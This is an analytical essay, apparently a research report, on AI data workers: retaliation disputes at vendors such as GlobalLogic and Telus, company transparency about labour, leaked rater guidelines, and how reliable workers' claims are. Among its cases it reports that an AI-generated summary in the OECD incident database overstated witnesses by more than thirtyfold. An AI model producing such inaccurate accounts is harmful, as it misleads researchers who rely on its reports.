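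Stackhouse's case is the most encouraging of these disputes for workers considering speaking out, but it had union support, a letter to Congress and a lot of press coverage, and most workers would have none of these. Stackhouse later said that "the threat of termination is always there". The raters lost their work on Google's products anyway when Google ended Appen's contract the following year.

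### The GlobalLogic layoffs

The dispute at GlobalLogic began in February 2025, when the company introduced a policy against discussing pay in its internal "social spaces" after Ricardo Levario had circulated the union's survey on pay and conditions. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports Levario's account that managers deleted posts about working conditions, held a meeting to discourage more of them, and then dismissed him for violating the policy.

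In a recording that supports part of this account, a manager encourages employees to share memes and jokes, but says that talk about "what's fair, money and days off" isn't appropriate to share with everyone. US law protects employees who discuss their working conditions with each other, whether or not they have a union. The recording is better evidence of the policy than one former employee's word, but it doesn't establish why GlobalLogic dismissed Levario.

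In September 2025, GlobalLogic laid off many more people. Wired reported more than 200 layoffs, and AFP almost 250, among the roughly 1,800 people who worked on Google's AI products. Andrew Lauzon, a union member who had campaigned for sick leave and paid time off, lost their job on 12 September and told AFP that the company wanted "docile annotators". GlobalLogic declined to comment to AFP. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for the workers' conditions.

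Automation is another plausible explanation for the layoffs. Internal documents seen by Wired, as quoted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, suggest that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically. A company that expects to need fewer raters might cut 200 jobs even if nobody had complained. However, GlobalLogic was still hiring at the time, and if it picked people because they had complained, automation wouldn't explain that choice. Comparing the names of those it kept and those it dismissed with a list of who had raised concerns would provide much better evidence than the number of layoffs.

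In December 2025, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) still listed Levario's case as open, ten months after the union filed it. The agency had received another charge over a dismissal in May, and NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) records a third, filed that December, over retaliation and coercive rules. Even a win might not deter other vendors, because the NLRB can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay and change its policies but can't impose punitive damages.

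A similar complaint had already failed. In 2023, the union accused Google of retaliation after more than 70% of a group of 118 Accenture workers, some of whom improved the answers of Google's search engine and chatbot, learned that they would lose their jobs. The NLRB dismissed the charge in March 2024 and rejected an appeal that October, according to its *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex; Google, LLC/Alphabet, Inc. (as joint employers)* (2023). The board later sided with the union on who employs these workers, and in April 2026 it ordered Google to bargain with the union as a joint employer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google can now contest that order in court.

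### The Barcelona moderators

Telus's Barcelona subsidiary moderated Facebook and Instagram for Meta from 2018. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) describes moderators there who worked in complete secrecy and had been told they would be tracking fake news. In 2025, after Meta ended the contract, Telus laid off 2,062 people under a deal with the main unions.

A smaller union, FIST, is asking the Catalan High Court to annul the layoffs, which it calls retaliation against workers who had used their legal rights. More than half of those laid off had started legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in, and some had sued over psychological harm, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). FIST says Telus moved the work to Austria, Germany and Slovakia to avoid these claims, of which more than 1,200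 were pending, according to Catalan News' *Catalan High Court hears case over mass layoffs of Meta contractors* (2026).

At the hearing on 15 September 2026, lawyers for Meta and Telus said that Telus had closed the site for economic reasons, because the work had ended with the contract. Meta's lawyer called its relationship with the Telus subsidiary "purely commercial". The loss of the contract explains the closure, but not why Meta ended the contract. If Meta ended it because of the lawsuits, the economic reason would itself be the result of retaliation. Meta may also have wanted lower costs or fewer moderators. The main unions accepted the deal, which counts slightly in the companies' favour.

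The court has not ruled. In November it suspended its decision until it could obtain Meta's agreements with the subcontractor (Solé Altimira, 2026, *La Justicia exige a Meta el contrato con la empresa*). The judges want the complete contract in translation (Barna News, 2026, *Court seeks Meta contract after Barcelona job cuts*). The contract could show how much control Meta had over the Barcelona office and on what terms it could leave, which the moderators had no way to find out. If FIST wins, the workers could get their jobs back, and the union estimates that a win would cost the companies more than €90 million.

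### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate secrets. Data workers read private conversations and see people in their homes, and the robot vacuum pictures showed what can happen when workers share such material. An NDA should forbid reviewers from repeating what users wrote. But reviewers can reveal that people read the chats, or that the privacy filter often fails, without exposing any user.

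Trade secrets are a reasonable concern too. A competitor can learn from guidelines and test prompts which weaknesses a client is trying to fix and how. Google reportedly left Scale AI because it feared that Meta would learn about its plans. Some facts about working conditions also have commercial value. The number of people working on an unreleased product suggests how much the client is investing in it. Pay is harder to call a trade secret, since vendors advertise their hourly rates to attract applicants.

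Moderation rules need some secrecy because spammers and abusers could use the details to stay just within them. Details of moderators' working conditions can also be exploited. If a moderator has five minutes to check a three-hour video, an uploader who knows this can put the forbidden part in the second hour. That is a good reason not to publish the exact time limits of a live moderation queue, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator. It also doesn't apply to a rater who compares two chatbot answers.

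None of these interests requires silence about unpaid hours, sick leave, dismissals or a moderator's own nightmares. A therapist has a duty of confidentiality anyway. The GlobalLogic manager didn't cite any of these interests. The ban applied to conversations among colleagues at the same company who already knew about the projects.

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee want to restrict NDAs to proprietary data. Taken literally, that might leave out users' private messages, so a better clause would also cover user data and the details of moderation rules. It should also state that workers may discuss their pay, hours, health and treatment with anyone, because a worker who can't afford a lawyer would otherwise still have to guess what the NDA allows.

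## What worker disclosures add to company disclosures

NDAs would matter much less if companies published the information they cover. Big AI developers publish a lot about their models, but very little about who labels their data, what those people earn and which rules they follow.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of these gaps. Researchers at Stanford and other universities started it in 2023 to compare the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. The Index has 100 indicators, such as whether a company states the size of its training data. A company gets one point for each indicator that its public information satisfies, so a high score shows that it discloses a lot, not that it behaves well. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

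*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gave ten companies an average score of 37. The average score rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

Both changes are partly due to changes in method. In 2024, companies began to submit their own reports, and much of the improvement came from information they first published there. In 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which explains part of the drop. But part of it reflects less openness. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

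The first Index had seven indicators on data labour. They covered whether a company used human labour, who employed the workers, where they lived, what they earned, what instructions and protections they had, and which outside firms were involved. On average, companies satisfied 17% of these. Meta and Anthropic each satisfied two, OpenAI one and Google none. BLOOMZ, a model from an open research collaboration, satisfied six, so most of the indicators could be met.

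In 2025, Wan and colleagues moved the subject into a broader group on data acquisition, with three indicators for human-made data:

- **Sources:** the company names its five largest sources of new human-made data, which could be vendors or its own staff.
- **Instructions:** it publishes what it tells the people at each source to do.
- **Labour practices:** it states their pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them work, and their protections.

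The third indicator is stricter than the old ones because a company needs all three parts for a single point. Oddly, a company also gets the point for saying it doesn't know the labour practices behind its data.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all scored zero on all three indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports, while the Index team prepared those for Anthropic and xAI. (CRFM is the Stanford research centre that hosts the Index.)

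Three of the companies disclosed almost nothing about data workers. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the answer to all three questions is "Not disclosed", and data workers appear only as "human trainers" in a general list of data sources. Meta's list, in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, doesn't mention annotators. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* found no information about how xAI acquires data of any kind.

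In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google said it withheld its sources because details about training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate the data. The Mercor breach shows that hackers do target vendors, so the concern is legitimate. But Google's use of GlobalLogic was already public, and wage figures are of little use to an attacker. Google also described labour guidelines it had developed with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. One step is to ensure that "all workers are paid above the local living wage", but Google did not state what its raters earn.

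Anthropic came closest to earning a point. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it uses internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. Anthropic also has wellbeing standards for crowd work vendors. The Index team called these standards significant information about protections but withheld the point because Anthropic had not disclosed pay. The standards would probably have counted under the 2023 indicators, so Anthropic's fall from two points to none doesn't prove that it became more secretive.

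Anthropic had also published rater instructions in earlier research, but the team did not count them because outsiders could not tell whether raters still used them. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described about 40 contractors and included some of their instructions. Companies evidently can publish such material, and did so more readily before chatbots became major products.

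Workers and their documents have filled part of this gap for all five companies, with material such as the Gemini raters' pay survey and the principles for Grok's tutors. But even if the Index accepted outside sources, this information wouldn't meet its requirements. For example, a rater might be able to name a vendor but not know whether it is one of the client's five largest sources.

### Model documentation and legal duties

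Companies mention data workers in other documents, but usually only in a phrase. In its system card for Claude 4, a report published with the model, Anthropic named "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its data sources. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". These phrases confirm that people did the work, but they do not identify the vendors or the rules the workers followed.

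Published behaviour rules are closer to the guidelines that data workers use. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labellers. However, in the 2025 version, OpenAI cautions that the public text may not include every detail. Outsiders can therefore learn what OpenAI wants from its models in general, but not how a rater should score a difficult case on a particular project.

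Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, has a similar gap. The January 2026 version mentions that Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines, for instance on medical advice or ambiguous cybersecurity requests, but does not include them. When it published the constitution, Anthropic said that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Claude therefore makes some of the comparisons that human raters used to make, and leaked guidelines for raters would not cover those.

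The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) puts human labour in the last category of data sources, "Other sources of data". Its examples include datasets that people labelled for the developer and human data from reinforcement learning. A developer only has to describe such data in narrative form and does not have to report vendors, wages, countries or instructions.

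This follows from the purpose of the summary. The Commission wants it to help copyright holders, people whose personal data companies collect, consumers, researchers and firms that build on the models. The Commission's list does not include the workers who made the data. The Commission also says it designed the template to keep confidential exactly how companies curate data and train models, which would cover most guidelines.

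Regulators can get somewhat more through the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, in which developers describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data". Developers have to give this to authorities only on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. The recommended length is 300 words for an answer that also covers how the company obtained and selected all its other data. That is enough to name a vendor and a method, but not to convey rules as long as Surge's 83 pages.

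In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five public summaries as of 12 January 2026, although the duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025. Major developers had released updated models in that time, but none had published a summary.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, dates from July 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from September. The prospect of fines probably encouraged the companies to release these summaries. But AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that collects the summaries,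 still lists 46 models without one and criticises the existing ones as vague and incomplete.

A summary can also disclose less about data workers than a company's voluntary documents. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data" from reinforcement learning among the types of text, but does not state whose preferences they were. Under "Other sources of data", it lists only physical texts that Anthropic had acquired. Anthropic may have counted contractors' data among its private datasets from third parties, since under the template companies report each dataset only once. Still, someone who read only this summary would not learn that Anthropic pays people to rate answers.

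xAI's disclosure improved slightly. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, updated for Grok 4.6, mentions data from "users and contractors". In 2025, the Index team had not found even that.

### Five disclosures compared with company documents

This table takes one worker disclosure about each of the five companies and compares it with the nearest company document.

| Worker disclosure | Nearest company document | How they compare |
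|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini raters had to rate specialist prompts that they only partly understood | Google's sourcing guidelines, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, which include identifying "appropriate workers for the desired task" | Contradicts, if Google applies the guidelines to this work |
| Meta: Sama's workers saw naked people in recordings from smart glasses | Meta's terms, which allow "automated or manual" review | Adds detail |
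| OpenAI: Project Lily contractors read ChatGPT conversations and summaries of users' memories | The California summary, in which OpenAI lists information from users | Adds detail |
| Anthropic: Surge gave workers on Claude lists of permitted and barred websites | The Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic mentions paid contractors | Not covered |
| xAI: tutors had to look out for "woke ideology" | The EU summary, in which xAI mentions contractors | Not covered |

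The only contradiction is weak, because Google could argue that a layperson is an appropriate worker for judging style and format, and it described the guidelines as steps that practitioners "can follow". Pay might be another. GlobalLogic's generalist raters earned an average of $17.47 an hour, which is well below a living wage in San Francisco but may be above it in a cheap rural county. We can't tell whether Google broke its own rule without knowing where the raters lived.

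Five cases are too few to estimate how often workers contradict companies, and some of the labels depend on which company document is compared with the workers' accounts. Meta's advertising slogan about privacy, for example, is much harder to reconcile with those accounts than Meta's terms are. But the Index results suggest that contradictions will be rare, because a company that answers "Not disclosed" has made no claim that a worker could contradict.

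Specific claims carry legal risk. The plaintiffs in the glasses lawsuit would have a weaker false advertising case if Meta had promised nothing about privacy. A cautious company therefore has reason to choose wording that fits many practices. Google lost a point on the Index because its description of its training data began with "for example", so readers could not tell whether the list was complete.

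Company documents also cover a whole model or company, while a worker may see one project for a few weeks. One worker's low pay on a project can't disprove a company's claim about average pay. It could disprove a claim that *all* workers earn a living wage, but companies make few claims that broad.

Companies often give specifics only after workers have spoken. Sama gave its own workload figure in response to the labellers' much higher ones, and Google explained its rule on skipping prompts after the new wording leaked. Comparing worker disclosures only with documents that already existed therefore understates how much the two sides disagree. It also misses one of the main benefits of worker disclosures: they let reporters ask questions precise enough to get a useful answer. Anthropic confirmed in response to such questioning that people review chats to improve its models.

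### When leaked rules became public rules

Companies have sometimes published their guidelines after a leak. In 2005, the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess published leaked instructions for Google's search raters, and later versions circulated among marketers who wanted their clients' websites to rank higher. Google published an abridged version in March 2013 and the full 160-page text in November 2015.

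The leaks are a poor explanation for the 2013 release, since Google had put up with them for eight years. Regulators' investigations gave Google another reason to explain itself. Two months before the release, the US Federal Trade Commission had closed an investigation into whether Google biased its search results, and the European Commission was still investigating.

The leaks may have mattered more in 2015. Google said it had revised the guidelines because people increasingly searched on phones, which explains the new version but not why Google published the whole text this time. Marketers already had full copies of earlier versions, so Google had less to lose by publishing. The leaks probably made the decision easier but probably weren't the main reason for it.

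There is a stronger case that a leak influenced what Facebook disclosed. In 2012, Amine Derkaoui, a Moroccan who had moderated Facebook content for about a dollar an hour, gave the website Gawker a copy of the moderation rules. Facebook did not publish its full guidelines in response. In May 2017, the Guardian reported on more than 100 leaked training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts for moderators. Facebook published the internal guidelines behind its Community Standards on 24 April 2018.

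TechCrunch reported that Monika Bickert, the executive in charge of the release, had been coordinating it since September 2017, four months after the Guardian's report and six months before the Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke. By that account, the release did not begin as a response to the scandal, although it came out two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica.

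We would expect this timing if the leak contributed to the release, but it doesn't rule out other causes. In June 2017, Germany passed a law that threatened social networks with large fines for leaving illegal posts online, and Facebook was also under pressure over Russian propaganda. Facebook said it wanted to help users understand its decisions and to get better feedback from experts. It might have published something without the leak, though perhaps later or in less detail. Evidence that Facebook had planned the release before May 2017 would considerably weaken the case that the leak contributed.

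Leaks still added information after Facebook published its moderation standards. In December 2018, the New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of Facebook's rulebooks for moderators, some of them outdated or wrong. Moderators evidently worked from much more than the public standards. Raters who work on models with a published constitution or Model Spec could also be using much more guidance than those documents contain.

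Google does not publish its guidelines for Gemini, but it still publishes those for search, even though website owners have a strong financial motive to exploit them. That weakens the case for keeping all of Gemini's guidelines secret. Secrecy is easier to justify for safety rules, because detailed examples of what a chatbot should refuse could help people get around the refusals. Rules on tone or formatting seem hard to misuse in the same way.

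### What company documents show that workers cannot see

Workers can't see most of what goes into a model. Meta told Stanford CRFM that it trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick took 7.38 million hours of chip time and caused an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Annotators could not have worked out these figures from their tasks.

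If raters made a million comparisons for such a model, each with 1,000 tokens of text, the comparisons would contain a billion tokens, or one 40,000th of the number Scout had already been trained on. Even a large leak of rating tasks would therefore reveal very little about which books or websites a model was trained on. Volume is a bad measure of the ratings' influence, though, since they come late in training and can change how a model uses what it has learned.

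Company documents also show that models do some of the work that raters might assume only people do. Google told Stanford CRFM that it uses earlier and current Gemini models to generate training data, including prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. It trains with feedback from humans and automated critics. Anthropic disclosed in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that some synthetic data came from unreleased models, and that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal versions.

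How much anyone can infer from leaked guidelines depends on how a company combines human and automated feedback. If most of the feedback on a project is automated, the human guidelines may explain little of the model's behaviour, even if every rater follows them carefully. But a company might use a small number of human ratings to decide what the automated system should reward, in which case the guidelines could still have a large influence. The companies don't disclose the proportions, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

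The documents can also clarify how a company obtained the chats that reviewers see. Anthropic says it may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback about a conversation. A contractor who reads a chat would not normally know whether the user had changed a setting or clicked a thumbs-down button. Workers can report which chats they saw, but showing that the company had no permission to use them requires other evidence.

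Outsiders can do little to check what companies publish about these matters. The Index gives points for disclosing information, whether or not it is accurate, and workers can't verify a count of trillions of tokens. The European Commission can at least check whether a company has filled in the EU template correctly. Worker disclosures could help the Commission decide what to ask, such as where Anthropic's summary accounts for the data its paid contractors produced.

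## How reliable worker disclosures are

The reliability of a data worker's claim depends mostly on whether the worker was in a position to know it. A rater can report from direct observation that the timer allowed ten minutes, but a rater who adds that Google cut the time to save money is probably guessing. News stories often mix these two kinds of claims, so readers have to separate them.

### What a worker can know

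Workers make three kinds of claims. They describe what they observed, such as a prompt on the screen or a manager's remark. They report what a document contains, such as a rule in the guidelines or the amount on a payslip. And they infer things they could not see, usually why a company did something or how it affected a model.

A worker's observation is good evidence that something happened at least once, but weaker evidence of how often, since people remember shocking tasks best. It can also include a guess. One of Sama's workers described videos from Meta's glasses that showed people on the toilet, and added, "I don't think they know" (Fortune, 2026). The worker saw the videos but inferred that the wearers didn't know. The inference is sensible, and the worker presented it as an inference.

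Workers may also have to guess where footage comes from. Vendors sometimes pay people to record videos, as in the Telus project that bought imitation security camera footage from Egyptians. A labeller could easily mistake the person in such a clip for a customer. That mistake is unlikely in the case of the glasses footage, because Meta confirmed that contractors review what its customers share. When a project is identified only by a code name, nobody outside the company could rule the mistake out.

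People also generalise from one project to a whole company. In the Guardian investigation that Casilli reposted, Rachael Sawyer had ten minutes for each task, and another rater's limit had dropped from 30 minutes to 15. Managers told a third rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, not to worry about time, then complained when a task took an hour. All three worked for GlobalLogic on Google's products, so it would be wrong to conclude from Sawyer's account that Google's raters all get ten minutes.

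Documents don't depend on memory, but they go out of date. TransPerfect counted more than 70 updates to Apple's guidelines within a year, so a version lasted about five days on average. Most of those updates probably changed little, but a worker who leaves with a copy can't know which parts will still apply a month later. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently.

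Workers usually get a client's rules through a vendor, so it can be harder to tell whose rules a document contains. Anthropic, for instance, said it had no part in making Surge's list of websites, which is easy to mistake for Anthropic's policy. The rule that let Gemini repeat a user's slurs also reached raters in a document from the vendor, GlobalLogic, and Google said its own hate speech policies had not changed.

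In the Gemini case, the Guardian found a public document that partly supports the raters. In December 2024, Google added a clause to its prohibited use policy for generative AI that allows exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", for example in art or education. Sawyer remembered the raters' rule changing in February 2025, and the GlobalLogic document dates from April. This timing makes it less likely that GlobalLogic invented the rule. But Google's clause requires a public benefit, while the raters' rule, as the Guardian described it, depended only on whether the model had come up with the material itself. Treating the raters' rule as Google's policy would therefore overstate what Google had publicly allowed.

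Someone could also have altered a document. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that outsiders could edit as well as read some of the Scale AI files that Business Insider found. Tampering seems unlikely, since few outsiders would have had the links, but a reader with only one copy of an editable file can't rule it out.

Workers go wrong most easily when they make inferences. Jackson-Artis once had to enter details on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, without any expertise, and pictured a newly diagnosed person "googling what I'm editing". Jackson-Artis knew what the task was and that it needed an expert. But a rater can't see what Google did with the result, and so can't know whether a patient read it. Google's standard reply doesn't settle this either, because it is about ratings and doesn't clearly cover text that workers write or edit.

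### Grievances, selection and retelling

Many people who speak publicly about data work want something from the companies, such as back pay, a union contract or damages. Naftali Wambalo, who accused Meta of dropping Sama because workers had talked, is also a petitioner in the moderators' lawsuit against Meta, according to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. Wambalo had not worked on the glasses project and knew about it from people who had. The accusation is a second-hand inference from an opponent of the company, so it needs outside support.

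Meta supplied some of that support when it told the BBC that it had "paused our work with Sama while we looked into these claims". The workers' claims therefore led to the pause that preceded the end of the contract. But Meta may have ended the contract because of something it found, such as careless handling of the footage, rather than because the workers had talked. Meta has at least as much reason as Wambalo to want its version believed.

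A motive to complain matters less when other people can check the claim. A union that wants higher wages may choose its examples carefully, but it can't change the figure on a payslip. The motive matters more for claims about bad management or product safety, where a worker who has just lost the job may sincerely judge the company more harshly.

Journalists also affect which workers' views get published. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, and all ten said they had become disillusioned. By the workers' own count, their group at GlobalLogic had grown to almost 2,000 people. The article mentions that some are thankful for the work but doesn't quote any of them. Reporters often look for sources through unions and support groups, where dissatisfied people are easier to find, and editors then prefer striking quotations.

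Further errors appear when others retell workers' accounts. The worst example from the glasses case is *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database. Its AI-generated summary states that "over 1,100 workers" had reported exposure to graphic and private content before Meta ended the contract. That is roughly the number of people Sama laid off. The Swedish reporters had interviewed 32 people, only nine of whom annotated data for Meta's AI, so the summary overstated the number of witnesses by a factor of more than 30. The page labels the text as AI-generated, but a researcher who counts affected workers from the database could easily miss the label.

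People can make the same sort of mistake without AI. Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shops where customers take what they want and leave without stopping at a till. In 2023, The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling videos to train the system and double-checking some transactions. When the story went viral the following year, many readers wrongly concluded that people in India, rather than an AI, were watching shoppers. The original report was mostly right, and Amazon acknowledged the labelling and checking, though it disputed the headcount. In a reply quoted by Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports*, it argued that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system has to be accurate.

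### How much a second account adds

Several accounts can make a claim much more credible, but only if the workers learned about it separately. This example is illustrative and all its numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a vendor secretly cuts the pay of slow raters. Suppose also that a worker is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, each independent account multiplies the odds by that ratio:

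odds after the account = odds before × 4

A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, so one account brings the odds to 1 to 1.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| No account | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One account | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent accounts | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent accounts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three accounts that repeat one chat message | 1 to 1 | 50% |

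When three workers repeat a message they all read, their agreement might add a little evidence that it is true, but only if they could have noticed an error and would have said so. Otherwise it adds none, because they would have read the same message whether or not it was true.

Data workers share chat channels and forums, so there is a serious risk that they repeat one another's claims. A reporter who interviews three raters from one channel may have only one source without knowing it. Copying between outlets is easier to detect, as with the reports on the Gemini skipping rule, which all relied on TechCrunch. In the glasses case, the Swedish investigation, the American lawsuit that cites it and the database entry all rest on the same interviews, so they are not three separate confirmations.

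The ratio of four is also too high for many inferences. If a project ends soon after bad publicity, workers will suspect retaliation whether or not it happened. Suppose they are only 1.2 times as likely to allege it when it is true as when it is false. Three independent accounts would then raise the probability of retaliation from 20% to only 30%. A suspicion about a client's motives shared by ten workers can therefore be weaker evidence than one worker's report of hearing a manager state them.

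### What silence can hide

Bayes' rule can help a researcher judge whether a practice occurred, but estimating how common it is also requires information about the workers who didn't talk. Equidem contacted 105 data workers in Colombia, and 75 declined. Even if all 30 who agreed had reported the same practice, such as unpaid training, the share among all 105 would still be uncertain. It could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those who declined had experienced it, to 100%, if they all had.

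The silent workers could make the true figure higher or lower. Some people stay quiet because they have nothing to report, others because they had the worst experiences and are the most afraid. More interviews with volunteers wouldn't solve this. It would help more to pick ten of the 75 at random and persuade them to answer one question anonymously. If six of the ten had done unpaid training, the best estimate for the whole group would be about 71%. With only ten people, the estimate would still be rough, but it would no longer depend on assuming that refusers are just like volunteers.

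Workers' silence hardly matters for some claims. If nine annotators are telling the truth, they are enough to establish that intimate recordings reached reviewers in Nairobi, because that claim requires only a few cases. They are far too few to establish what share of the recordings were intimate. Critics who dismiss the investigation because the group was small have a valid objection only to claims about that share.

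### What became of eight claims

This table follows eight claims from the cases covered so far to where they stood in early December 2026.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors review what wearers share with Meta AI | Observation | Meta confirmed it |
| Contractors read users' ChatGPT conversations | Observation and documents | OpenAI confirmed it when it described how it filters the chats first |
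| Gemini raters could no longer skip most specialist prompts | Document | The guidance confirms it, and Google explained the wording |
| Sama's junior labellers took home less than $2 an hour on OpenAI's project | Document | Payslips confirm it |
| Those labellers had to get through 150 to 250 passages a shift | Observation | Sama disputed it and gave a figure of 70 |
| Moderating Facebook harmed the mental health of moderators in Nairobi | Observation of symptoms, inference about the cause | Still in dispute |
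| Meta dropped Sama because its workers had talked | Inference | Meta gave another reason |
| More than 1,100 workers reported seeing graphic or private footage | Retelling | Wrong: the reporters interviewed 32 people |

Companies confirmed two of the claims, and documents confirmed another two. Three remain in dispute, and the original reporting corrects one. No court has confirmed any of them. The moderators' lawsuits are the most likely to produce a ruling, but *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still described an open dispute in mid-November, more than four years after Daniel Motaung sued. The disagreement over the labellers' workload may never be resolved, because the best evidence would be Sama's task logs, and Perrigo reported the same month that Sama was liquidating.

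The four confirmed claims are all about things workers saw or documents they had, and the claim about Meta's motive is unresolved. This pattern is expected, but eight claims are too few to prove it, and choosing different claims would change the count. For instance, if the dispute over Apple's guidelines were added, there would be as many disputed claims as confirmed ones.

The tally also includes only published claims, which probably makes workers look more accurate than they are. Suppose reporters hear 100 tips, half of them true. They publish the 20 true ones they can document and, by mistake, two false ones. About 91% of the published claims would then be true, although only half of the tips were. The other 30 true tips would go unpublished, so an unpublished claim isn't necessarily false. The worker may just have had no copy of a document that would support it.

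A company's confirmation can also cover only part of a story. Meta's confirmation, for example, did not cover the intimate footage. Companies have a reason to confirm only the least embarrassing part of a claim, and readers can easily mistake that for confirmation of the rest.

### Research on employees' reports

Nobody seems to have measured how often data workers' public claims are true. But researchers have found that ordinary employees' complaints contain useful information about their companies.

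Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, studied anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor. They built an index of misconduct risk from words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that did not, then tested it on separate data. The index improved predictions of violations even after accounting for each company's size, industry, performance, press coverage and past violations. It worked best for predicting misconduct further in the future, particularly at companies with little history of it.

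The telling words in the reviews are surprisingly ordinary, and include "bureaucracy", "favoritism", "hostile" and "strict", which the watchdog group Good Jobs First quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Most of the reviewers were presumably complaining about a bad place to work rather than alleging a crime. Complaints about pressure and unfair managers can be early signs of something worse, which is a reason not to dismiss what workers say just because they have a grievance. But an index built from many reviews can be useful even if many of the individual reviews are wrong.

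In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer problems, as they explained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

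The correlation between busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits may exist simply because well-run companies have both. Either way, ranking data work vendors by their number of complaints would be a mistake, because a vendor with none may treat its workers well or may have frightened them into silence.

In later work on the same kind of data, Stubben and Welch compared first-hand reports with second-hand ones, in which people pass on what they heard from someone else. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate the second-hand reports. The researchers argue that few people bother to report a petty problem on someone else's behalf, while people with serious first-hand knowledge may be too afraid to speak.

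There are two problems with taking this result to mean that second-hand reports are more reliable than first-hand ones. First, second-hand reports are more often about accounting or business integrity, according to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019), and such claims may be easier to substantiate with records than a quarrel with a supervisor. Second, "substantiated" means that management accepted the report. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, ran experiments to explain the gap and found that managers tend to suspect people who report first-hand of acting in their own interest. If managers are also suspicious of true first-hand reports, the gap partly measures their distrust.

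Welch (2020) writes that if two people report the same event, the first-hand account is probably more accurate, and attributes the advantage of second-hand reports to who decides to speak. The abstract of *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), a Harvard Business Review article about two million reports from the same years, describes second-hand reports as "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated. That is a much bigger difference than the earlier figure of 47.7%, though it could reflect a new calculation.

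These findings only partly apply to outsourced workers. The hotline studies cover people reporting to listed American companies, while a data worker may be a contractor in Nairobi or Medellín with an NDA and no hotline. A Glassdoor review of GlobalLogic also describes the vendor rather than its client, Google, so the research gives some reason to take workers' complaints about a vendor seriously but much less reason to use them to predict misconduct by Google.

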